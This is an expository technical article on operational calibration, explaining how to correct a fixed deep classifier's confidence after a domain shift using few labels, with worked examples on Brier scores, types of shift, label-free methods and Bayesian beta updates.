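# Correcting a deep classifier's confidence in a new domain with few labels

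## Classifier confidence, calibration and the move to a new domain

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as X-ray images or film reviews, into a fixed set of classes. With every prediction it outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the prediction is right. People use this number to decide which predictions to act on and which to check. The confidence often becomes inaccurate when a classifier moves from its training domain, the data distribution it was trained on, to a deployment domain, the distribution it is used on. In *Operational Calibration*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) gave that name to correcting a fixed classifier's confidence for its deployment domain with few labels.

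They illustrate the problem with a hospital that wants software to classify its radiology images. Collecting enough good images and training a network in-house would cost too much, so the hospital buys a finished classifier from an outside supplier. Privacy rules and the supplier's property rights may prevent the hospital from seeing the training data. It also cannot rely on the supplier's accuracy figures, because its patients and machines may differ from those behind the training data. The radiology department has plenty of unlabelled images, but true labels are harder to get because confirming a diagnosis may take a surgical biopsy.

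In this scenario, the hospital first estimates the classifier's overall accuracy on its own patients and decides whether to adopt it. If it does, it still has to find out which individual predictions to trust. Li and colleagues worry most about a confident but wrong prediction of "benign" on a pathology image, which could lead a doctor to overlook a malignant tumour.

### From raw scores to confidence

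For each input $x$, the hidden layers of the network compute a vector $z$, the output of the last hidden layer. The final layer turns $z$ into one raw score per class, $h = W^\top z + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. These raw scores, or logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{h_j}}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K.$$

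The predicted class is the one with the largest $\hat p_i$, and the confidence is that largest value. Suppose an image receives raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the first class with confidence 0.67.

The formula does not ensure that the confidence of 0.67 matches how often the classifier is right. Doubling all three scores raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the predicted class. The standard corrections, temperature scaling with one fitted number and Platt scaling with two, rely on this ability to adjust the confidence while keeping the predicted class the same.

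Whether a confidence is any good depends on correctness, which is 1 if the prediction matches the true label and 0 if it does not. Take ten predictions, each with confidence 0.8. If eight turn out correct, the confidence is calibrated; if only six do, the classifier is overconfident. In general, calibration requires that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

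The probability in this definition is taken over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so a classifier can be calibrated in the training domain and miscalibrated in the deployment domain with the same weights. Calibration is also a property of groups of predictions, since any single prediction is either right or wrong.

Confidence calibration concerns only the predicted class and is all a user needs to know whether to trust a given prediction. Stricter notions include *complete* calibration, which requires the whole list of class probabilities to be accurate, and *classwise* calibration, which requires this of each class separately. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes all three.

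A deep classifier can be miscalibrated even without a change of domain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old 5-layer design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, even though the training and test images came from the same distribution. Moving to a new domain adds to any calibration error that remains after training.

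### Measuring the error

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. With $a_i$ for the correctness of prediction $i$ and $c_i$ for its confidence,

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - c_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. If a prediction is right with true probability $q$ and the classifier gives it confidence $c$, the expected squared error is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which simplifies to $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero exactly when $c = q$, so a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

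Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have confidence 0.6, and two of those are correct. The first five contribute $4 \times 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85$ to the sum of squared errors and the other five contribute $2 \times 0.16 + 3 \times 0.36 = 1.40$, so the Brier score is $2.25/10 = 0.225$.

That figure mixes several things, and a decomposition published by Allan Murphy in 1973 separates them. Put predictions with the same confidence into groups $D_1, \dots, D_M$. Write $\text{conf}(D_m)$ for a group's confidence, $\text{acc}(D_m)$ for its share of correct predictions and $\text{acc}$ for the accuracy overall. Then

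$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|D_m|}{N}\big(\text{conf}(D_m)-\text{acc}(D_m)\big)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|D_m|}{N}\big(\text{acc}(D_m)-\text{acc}\big)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

(The version Li and colleagues print omits the group size $|D_m|$ from the resolution term. The equation is exact when all members of a group share one confidence, and approximate when a group covers an interval such as 0.8 to 0.9.)

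Reliability measures the distance between confidence and observed accuracy, so despite its name a small value is good. Resolution measures how well the confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, so a large value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so changing the confidences does not affect it. In the ten-prediction example the accuracy is 0.6, and the terms are $0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.025$ for reliability, $0.5 \times 0.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.04$ for resolution and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for uncertainty. The table gives the results for the same ten predictions with other confidences.

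| Confidence given to the ten predictions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five (original) | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 for the six right, 0 for the four wrong | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the third row, every prediction has a confidence of 0.6. This is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores worse than the overconfident original because it no longer distinguishes good predictions from bad ones. A correction that only drives reliability to zero can therefore make a classifier less useful.

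Two other measures are common in the literature. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the classifier gave to the true classes.

Expected calibration error is 0.15 for the original ten predictions and 0 for the constant 0.6, so the useless confidence gets the better score. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the choice of bins can influence the result and that the measure is sensitive to small test sets, which is a serious problem for anyone with fifty biopsies. The Brier score avoids the first problem because it doesn't use bins.

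Published Brier scores use different scales. Roschewitz and colleagues sum the squared error over all classes, whereas Li and colleagues use only the squared error for the predicted class. With two classes, the first score is exactly twice the second, but with more classes no fixed factor converts one into the other.

### When a prediction is worth acting on

Confidence matters because somebody decides something with it. Let acting on a correct prediction bring a gain of 1, acting on a wrong one a loss of $u$, and doing nothing cost nothing. If the prediction is right with probability $c$, the expected gain from acting is

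$$c \cdot 1 - (1-c)\,u = c(1+u) - u,$$

which is positive when $c$ exceeds

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{1+u}.$$

The break-even threshold $\lambda$ is 0.8 if a mistake loses four times what a correct prediction gains ($u = 4$). It rises to 0.9 if a mistake loses nine times the gain.

Overconfidence can lead the user to act at an expected loss. With $u = 4$, a confidence of 0.9 implies an expected gain of $0.9 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ per action. If such predictions are right only 70% of the time, the user instead loses an average of $0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 = 0.5$ per action. Reporting a confidence of 0.92 when the true probability is 0.99 changes no decision at this threshold, though it does affect the Brier score.

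Resolution also affects the user's decisions. If $u = 3$, then $\lambda = 0.75$. In the example of ten predictions, a user given confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 acts on the first five, wins four times, loses once and gains 1 overall. With the calibrated constant of 0.6, the user never acts and gains nothing.

The model's least realistic assumption is that declining to act has no penalty. In medical imaging, the usual alternative is human review. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes systems that send low-confidence images to a physician, which takes the physician's time. If declining to act has a penalty of $d$, the same algebra gives a threshold of $(u-d)/(1+u)$. With $u = 4$ and $d = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The decision rule still depends on the confidence matching the actual probability of being correct.

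### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify moves between domains by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather forecasting as an example, because today's atmospheric conditions produce tomorrow's weather by physical laws. When a model moves from a dry season to a wet one, humid days become more common in its inputs, but the same conditions lead to rain as often as before.

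In label shift, by contrast, the class frequencies, $p(y)$, change, but the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. Class frequencies differ widely between hospitals. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases from Emory University were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University and 447 of 449 in a third collection, iCAD. This would be pure label shift only if malignant masses looked alike at all three sites, and benign masses did too. That is doubtful, because Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and iCAD's were older.

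Conditional shift, also known as concept shift, is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so the same input now has a different label, or the same label with a different probability. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish skin-lesion labels that a doctor assigns by eye from labels that a biopsy confirms. Suppose a classifier is trained on doctors' visual judgements and then used in a clinic that labels lesions only by biopsy. A benign lesion that looks malignant would be labelled malignant in the training domain and benign in the deployment domain, even though the photograph is identical.

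Moving a classifier to a new domain seldom involves only one kind of shift. In *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022) name human tissue, physicians' labelling and the physical settings of imaging equipment as sources of variation between medical datasets. When Roschewitz and colleagues moved chest X-ray classifiers from one public collection to another, the scanners, patient population and disease prevalence all changed. Their eye-disease data came from the United States, India and France, and the equipment ranged from high-quality scanners to mobile phone cameras. A hospital that has just bought a classifier will rarely know which combination of shifts it faces.

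### The task, and how it differs from fine-tuning

Li and colleagues consider a trained classifier whose predictions stay fixed, a set $S$ of $N$ unlabelled examples from the deployment domain, and a budget for labelling $n$ of those examples, where $n$ is much smaller than $N$. The task is to find a function $\hat c(x)$ that gives a confidence for the classifier's prediction on each input and minimises the Brier score over all of $S$.

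The difficulty is that the Brier score over $S$ depends on whether each of the $N$ predictions is correct, but the user learns this for only $n$ of them and can only infer it for the rest. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the sets available for labelling held between 480 and 5,000 examples. Their tests with limited labelling used a tenth of each set, or 48 to 500 labels.

The definition allows $\hat c$ to depend on the original confidence alone or also on the input. If it depends only on the original confidence, two inputs with confidence 0.9 always receive the same correction. The Gaussian-process method that the same researchers propose also uses the input, so it may leave one input's confidence at 0.9 and lower the other's to 0.3.

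Ordinary calibration fits its correction on data held out from the training domain, whereas this task uses labels from the deployment domain. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the benefit of standard corrections shrinks sharply as the shift from the training data grows, and that under severe shift they can make calibration worse.

An engineer with new labels might first consider fine-tuning, which continues training the network on labelled deployment examples. This changes the weights and hence the predictions. If it works, accuracy rises, and the uncertainty term of the Brier score changes too. Operational calibration does not change accuracy. It cannot correct a wrong diagnosis, only lower its confidence enough for someone to check it.

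A shortage of labels is a reason to correct only the classifier's confidence. Li and colleagues argue that even thousands of labelled examples may be too few to fine-tune the large networks common in medical imaging, and that someone who buys a network may not know training details such as the learning rate. On three of their own image tasks, they fine-tuned with every label they had (5,000, 480 and 5,000) and could not improve test accuracy. Where fine-tuning does work, one can fine-tune until accuracy stops rising, then use the remaining labels to correct the confidence.

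With only two classes, correcting confidence is less distinct from fine-tuning because it can also change the prediction. If the corrected confidence is 0.3, the other class has probability 0.7, and a sensible user would reverse the prediction. Li and colleagues observed this in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where their correction served as an effective form of fine-tuning. With more than two classes, low confidence suggests that the predicted class may be wrong but does not identify the right one.

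## Why confidence goes wrong after the move, and why unlabelled data cannot settle it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its average accuracy on the inputs that receive that confidence. It may still always be right on some of those inputs and usually wrong on others. A new domain can contain the two kinds in different proportions, so the same confidence can correspond to a different average accuracy there.

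Suppose a chest X-ray classifier assigns 0.9 confidence to images from both fixed and portable machines, but is right on all of the fixed-machine images and only 40% of the portable ones. In the training domain, one sixth of the images given 0.9 confidence came from portable machines, so accuracy on them was $\tfrac56 \times 1 + \tfrac16 \times 0.4 = 0.9$. At a new hospital, half of them come from portable machines, and accuracy drops to 0.7. The classifier's accuracy on each type of image is unchanged, so this is a pure covariate shift, but the classifier is no longer calibrated.

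### Shared and input-specific error

At the new hospital, the stated confidence of 0.9 is wrong in two ways. The shared error is the gap between 0.9 and the average accuracy of 0.7, and it affects every image with that confidence. The input-specific error is the spread around that average, because the confidence should be 1 for images from fixed machines and 0.4 for images from portable machines.

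Write $q(x)$ for the true probability that the prediction on input $x$ is right, and $\bar q$ for its average over all inputs with stated confidence $c$. The expected Brier score on those inputs is

$$\underbrace{(c-\bar q)^2}_{\text{shared}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{input-specific}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[q(1-q)]}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The remainder stays even if every input gets its true probability. The table shows this calculation for the new hospital. Its last column gives the user's total gain over 100 predictions at a break-even threshold of 0.8 ($u = 4$).

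| Confidence after correction | Shared | Input-specific | Remainder | Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all (no correction) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.25 | −50 |
| 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 for fixed machines, 0.4 for portable | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | +50 |

Correcting every confidence to 0.7 stops the user from losing money, but it also stops the user from acting on the fifty images that the classifier always gets right. Only separate corrections let the user act on those images. In the Brier decomposition, both approaches bring the reliability term to zero, but separate corrections also raise resolution from 0 to 0.09.

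Separate corrections need more information, however. With 20 labels, a user can estimate one common accuracy of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.10. If the labels are split evenly between the two kinds of machine, the portable ones get ten, and the standard error of their estimated accuracy is about 0.15. The user must also know which group each image belongs to, and real datasets seldom identify the relevant groups.

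A change in the inputs does not always spoil calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that, under covariate shift, accuracy at a given confidence stays the same if and only if the average of $q(x)$ over the inputs with that confidence is the same in both domains. In its example, each input is a single number, and the inputs are centred on −0.5 in the training domain and on 0.5 in the deployment domain. The classifier's confidence and $q(x)$ both depend only on the number's absolute value. At a confidence of 0.75, the inputs are −1 and 1, and $q(x)$ is 0.5 for both. The move makes 1 more common and −1 rarer, but the average stays at 0.5. In the X-ray example the average falls from 0.9 to 0.7 because the two types of image have different values of $q(x)$.

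### How large the errors are

*Beyond Overconfidence* complicates researchers' long-held view that neural networks are overconfident, and more so after a shift. It tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and on 97 shifted versions of it. Of these, 95 were made by applying artificial corruptions, such as fog or blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were real shifts. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs that researchers gathered later by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs selected because an older network misclassified them.

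Three of the networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, come from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Their confidence was too low on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%), but its expected calibration error was higher (0.094 versus 0.038).

A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it offset part of the newer networks' original underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the three older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Correcting an underconfident network with training-domain labels is therefore risky. Temperature scaling raises its confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy then drops on corrupted ones. With temperature scaling, EVA's calibration error was 0.018 higher than without it at the second-highest corruption severity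 and 0.034 higher at the highest.

A hospital cannot count on the robustness seen on ImageNet. When the researchers fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose together with classification error for every architecture they tried, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute that robustness to extensive pretraining on images similar to ImageNet's, which is seldom possible in medicine.

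Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight image-classification tasks and tested them under real shifts, including tissue slides with different staining, mammograms from other machines, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings instead of photographs. They combined five ways of training with ten corrections applied afterwards. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch, but still benefited from a correction.

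For single models, the most reliable correction in that study was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the labelled examples from the training domain and give each photograph an equal probability for every class. About one texture for every ten ordinary examples worked well. Equal probabilities push the fitted temperature up, which lowers confidence on all inputs. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shifted data. On several tasks, though, adding textures worsened calibration in the training domain, as expected if it mainly lowers confidence. It suits a network that the shift has left overconfident. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts of ImageNet, so lowering its confidence would have worsened its calibration.

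The largest errors appear in experiments by Dong and colleagues, who trained small networks on two collections of digits and applied them to a third. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percent, averaged over ten runs. Temperature scaling used labels from the training domain only. The importance-weighting method, TransCal, and the researchers' own expectation-consistency method also used unlabelled images from the deployment domain.

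| Deployment domain and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | Expectation consistency | With deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (postal digits), ResNet20 | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.36 | 5.25 | 2.23 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 8.52 | 0.30 |
| SVHN (house numbers), LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.03 |
| SVHN (house numbers), DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 38.4 | 0.86 |

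The classifiers in the house-number rows are too inaccurate to deploy. If the 80.8% calibration error is all overconfidence, accuracy was at most 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. Calibrating such a classifier mostly means lowering its confidence to match its poor accuracy, so the tiny errors in the last column do not show that its confidence became useful. The expectation-consistency method also retrains the network, which changed accuracy by between −1.15 and +2.12 percentage points in these tests, so it does not strictly solve the problem of calibrating a fixed classifier.

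A user can't be sure from these measurements whether a classifier will be overconfident or underconfident after the move, or how large the error will be. Both depend on the network, its pretraining and the particular move.

### Correcting without deployment labels

Several families of methods try to correct confidence using only unlabelled deployment data. Each needs an assumption that connects the labels in the training domain to the missing labels in the deployment domain.

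Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It reuses labelled examples from the training domain but gives more weight to those that are common in the deployment domain. The weight of an input is the ratio of its two frequencies, $w(x) = p_{\text{dep}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the identity behind it. For any loss $\ell(x,y)$, such as the squared error of a corrected confidence,

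$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dep}}[\ell] = \sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,w(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,\ell].$$

The middle step requires $p(y\mid x)$ to be the same in both domains. It also requires overlap, which means that every input possible in the deployment domain must also be possible in the training domain. Otherwise, the ratio would divide by zero.

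The weights can be estimated by training a second classifier to predict which domain an input comes from. With equal numbers of X-rays from both domains, this classifier would give a portable-machine image a probability of 0.75 of coming from the new hospital. The image's weight is the corresponding odds, $0.75/0.25 = 3$. Images from fixed machines get a weight of 0.6. The weighted accuracy of the training-domain predictions is then $\tfrac56 \times 0.6 \times 1 + \tfrac16 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, which matches the accuracy at the new hospital and requires no new labels.

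The method becomes fragile when the domains differ a lot. If only one training image in a thousand came from a portable machine, each of those images would need a weight of 500. By a standard measure of effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, 10,000 labelled images would then be worth about 40 equally weighted ones. Afrin and Shihab list four reasons why estimated weights can fail: a change in $p(y\mid x)$, a lack of overlap, a poor model of the ratio, and too little data. A failure therefore does not prove that the covariate-shift assumption was wrong.

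A different approach estimates how accurate the classifier is in the deployment domain and adjusts its confidence to match. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, do this in three steps:

1. Estimate overall accuracy in the deployment domain without labels. One way is to make 50 altered copies of a labelled training-domain set, by cropping or blurring for example, and fit a line that relates the accuracy on each copy to its distance from the original in the network's features. The line then predicts accuracy at the distance of the deployment data.
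2. Sort the training-domain examples into bins by confidence and multiply the accuracy in every bin by the ratio of estimated deployment accuracy to training accuracy.
3. Choose the temperature at which confidence on the deployment data comes closest to these reduced accuracies.

If accuracy falls by the same proportion at every level of confidence, a drop in overall accuracy from 0.90 to 0.72 multiplies each confidence bin's accuracy by 0.8. A bin at 0.95 then falls to 0.76, and one at 0.50 falls to 0.40. This assumption is plausible when a shift affects easy and hard images alike, but doubtful for a two-class classifier, because an accuracy of 0.40 would make its least confident predictions worse than a coin toss.

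Penso and Goldberger tested the method on Office-home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. They adapted the networks to the new style with unlabelled images, then calibrated them. For one type of adapted network, the average calibration error over nine moves was 31.34% without correction, and their method reduced it to 7.93%. Temperature scaling with deployment labels reduced it to 5.22%. Two importance-weighting methods reduced it only to 24.36% and 22.09%, while plain temperature scaling on training-domain labels reduced it to 16.73%. For another type of network, one of the weighting methods increased the error from 24.01% to 29.64%. In his later thesis, Penso concludes that existing label-free methods often fail when the gap between the domains is large.

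The accuracy estimate can also miss a change altogether. In the X-ray example, every image has a confidence of 0.9 in both domains, so an estimate based only on the distribution of confidence would stay at 0.9 even though the true accuracy has dropped to 0.7. An estimate that uses the network's features might do better if those features distinguish the two kinds of machine.

Label-shift correction assumes that the classes look the same as before and only their frequencies have changed. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier during a pandemic, when the disease it detects becomes more common. If the classifier was calibrated in the training domain, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of class $k$:

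$$p_{\text{dep}}(k\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{train}}(k\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(k)}{p_{\text{train}}(k)}.$$

If the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 40%, the odds of disease rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the predicted odds of disease for every image must also be multiplied by six. A prediction of "disease" with confidence 0.7 rises to 0.93, while a prediction of "healthy" with confidence 0.9 falls to 0.6. A correction that raises or lowers both confidences together cannot make these changes.

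The new share of diseased patients has to be estimated from unlabelled images. If the classifier flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones in the training domain, and flags 38% of all patients during the pandemic, the share $r$ satisfies $0.8r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.38$, which gives $r = 0.4$. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) instead correct each image's probabilities for an assumed share, average the corrected probabilities to get a new share, and repeat until the share stops changing. Both calculations go wrong if the pandemic also changes how diseased lungs look, or if the hospital buys new scanners at the same time.

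The hospital that bought its classifier from a supplier may also be unable to use importance weighting or the estimated-accuracy method, because both need labelled data from the training domain, which the supplier may not release. For label-shift correction, the supplier only has to provide the class frequencies in the training domain and a classifier that was calibrated there.

### Two worlds with identical unlabelled data

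Could a cleverer method avoid such assumptions? Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Imagine a deployment domain in which every input is the same and receives the same confidence. In world A, 1/4 of the predictions are correct, and in world B, 3/4. The labelled training data are identical in both worlds, and so are the unlabelled deployment data. Any method that uses only these data must return the same corrected confidence $q$ in both. Its calibration error is $|q - \tfrac14|$ in world A and $|q - \tfrac34|$ in world B. By the triangle inequality,

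$$\left|q-\tfrac14\right| + \left|q-\tfrac34\right| \;\ge\; \tfrac34 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12,$$

so at least one of the two errors is 1/4 or more. The best compromise, $q = \tfrac12$, is off by exactly 1/4 in both worlds. More unlabelled data would not help, because even an infinite amount would be the same in A and B. Picking $q$ at random does not help either, since the inequality holds for every $q$.

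The same argument applies to domains with varied inputs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is at least the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. Suppose two worlds have the same inputs but accuracies of 1/4 and 3/4. A correction that uses only unlabelled data gives the same average confidence in both, and that average differs from at least one of the accuracies by 1/4 or more. If the accuracies were 0 and 1, the calibration error would be at least 1/2 in one of the worlds.

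The proof also shows why importance weighting needs overlap. If the repeated input never occurs in the training domain, both worlds are compatible with covariate shift, because the training data contain no labels for that input. Predicting accuracy instead of calibrating confidence does not avoid the problem. Moreo proves that a perfect solution to any one of three tasks (calibration, estimating class frequencies and predicting accuracy) would yield a solution to the other two. A way to predict accuracy without assumptions would therefore yield the calibration method that Afrin and Shihab rule out.

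Even knowing the overall accuracy would not be enough to determine the calibration error. In another of their constructions, a model gives half of its answers a 1/4 probability of being correct and the other half a 3/4 probability. In one deployment domain these probabilities are accurate. In another they are reversed, so the answers given 1/4 are right three times out of four. Overall accuracy is 1/2 in both domains, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. A hospital that has measured only the classifier's accuracy on its own patients could not tell these two cases apart.

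### When an assumption can stand in for labels

The proof concerns the worst case, but real deployment domains are not chosen to defeat label-free methods, and there is often good reason to believe a particular assumption. If a hospital keeps its scanners and diagnostic criteria, and only the number of patients with pneumonia changes with the season, label shift is a reasonable description. If a clinic starts to receive more of a kind of patient that was already well represented in the training data, covariate shift may be a reasonable description. The correction then requires no biopsies and can be in place on the first day. Afrin and Shihab accept this, concluding that reliable confidence requires either evidence from the deployment domain or an assumption that someone has defended.

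The estimated-accuracy method's assumption suited the Office-home tests described above, where the method removed 23.4 percentage points of calibration error, about 90% of what temperature scaling removed with deployment labels. But the expectation-consistency method still left large errors on the house-number images.

Unlabelled data can expose some bad assumptions. If a classifier can tell the two domains' images apart almost perfectly, they probably overlap too little for importance weighting; Afrin and Shihab found this problem with texts from different language tasks. Label shift requires the new images to be a mixture of the old classes, so a batch of images darker than any in the training domain rules it out. But unlabelled data cannot test whether $p(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same, because worlds A and B differ only in $p(y\mid x)$. Someone who knows how the images and labels were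 produced has to judge that.

A few labels can settle a question that unlimited unlabelled data cannot. In the example of worlds A and B, someone who checks eleven randomly chosen predictions and goes by the majority will pick the wrong world only 3.4% of the time.

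## Treating stated confidence as a prior belief

Eleven labels are enough to tell world A from world B because accuracy there can only be 1/4 or 3/4. A real group of predictions can have any accuracy between 0 and 1. If eight of eleven checked predictions turn out correct, and the user had no earlier opinion, the accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90. But the user does have something else to go on, since the classifier stated a confidence for each of those predictions. Li and colleagues treat that confidence as a prior belief, meaning a probability held before seeing the evidence, and use the labels to revise it. Their reasoning has four steps:

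1. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct.
2. This estimate draws on a training set far larger than any set of labels the user can afford.
3. Some of what the network learned from that training set still holds in the deployment domain.
4. The user should therefore start from the stated confidence and let the labels move it.

A biased estimate can still be useful. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes using confidence to predict a classifier's accuracy on an unlabeled dataset. The method first adjusts the confidence to correct for overconfidence. If the adjusted confidence averages 0.85 over 1,000 predictions, the method predicts that 850 are right.

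A large training set can reveal patterns that fifty labels cannot, such as which classes are easy to confuse or which kinds of image are hard to classify.

The third step is the most likely to fail. A shift can distort the level of the confidence, how it ranks predictions, or both. Suppose predictions with confidence 0.9 are now right 70% of the time and those with confidence 0.6 are right 40% of the time. Both confidences are 0.2 too high, but the predictions with higher confidence are still right more often. In other cases, the confidence says little about accuracy. For the digit classifiers that Dong and colleagues applied to house numbers, a stated confidence of 0.9 would have been a very bad starting point for estimating accuracy.

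The last step is needed because each source is weak by itself. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers studied how to compare a classifier's performance on two groups of people when labels are few (*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, 2020). In their simulation, estimating the difference between the groups' true-positive rates (the share of positive cases that the classifier catches) to within 0.01 took at least 96,000 labels. Averaging the raw confidence over unlabelled people needs no labels, but the result is biased if the classifier is miscalibrated. They therefore used the few labels to correct the confidence, then averaged the corrected values over everyone.

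### Updating the accuracy of a group

The simplest exact version of the update concerns a group of predictions with mean confidence $s$ and unknown accuracy $\theta$. A beta distribution, written $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. Setting

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(N_0 s,\; N_0(1-s)\big)$$

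gives a prior with mean $s$. The number $N_0$ is the prior strength, and a larger value concentrates the prior more tightly around $s$.

The user now labels $n$ predictions drawn at random from the group and finds $r$ of them correct. The probability of that result is proportional to $\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}$. Multiplying it by the prior density adds the exponents, so the updated distribution, or posterior, is again a beta distribution:

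$$\theta \mid \text{labels} \sim \text{Beta}\big(N_0 s + r,\; N_0(1-s) + n - r\big), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{N_0 s + r}{N_0 + n}.$$

The prior thus has the same effect as $N_0$ extra labelled examples, of which the classifier predicted a fraction $s$ correctly. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, so it is also the best confidence to report under the Brier score.

Suppose the stated confidence is 0.9 and six of ten checked predictions are correct. The table shows the result for three prior strengths and for a uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which ignores the stated confidence and makes every accuracy equally likely. The last column gives the 95% credible interval, which contains the accuracy with 95% probability if the prior is appropriate.

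| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: Beta(1, 1) | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| $N_0 = 2$: Beta(1.8, 0.2) | Beta(7.8, 4.2) | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.88 |
| $N_0 = 10$: Beta(9, 1) | Beta(15, 5) | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| $N_0 = 100$: Beta(90, 10) | Beta(96, 14) | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.93 |

All four rows use the same ten labels. The interval for $N_0 = 100$ is narrow because the user assumed a strong prior, and it excludes the observed share of 0.6. The choice of $N_0$ also affects decisions. At a break-even threshold of 0.8 ($u = 4$), only the user with $N_0 = 100$ acts on these predictions. If the true accuracy is 0.6, that user loses an average of $0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 = 1$ per action.

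The posterior mean can also be written as a weighted average of the stated confidence and the observed share of correct predictions:

$$\frac{N_0 s + r}{N_0 + n} = \frac{N_0}{N_0+n}\, s + \frac{n}{N_0+n}\cdot\frac{r}{n}.$$

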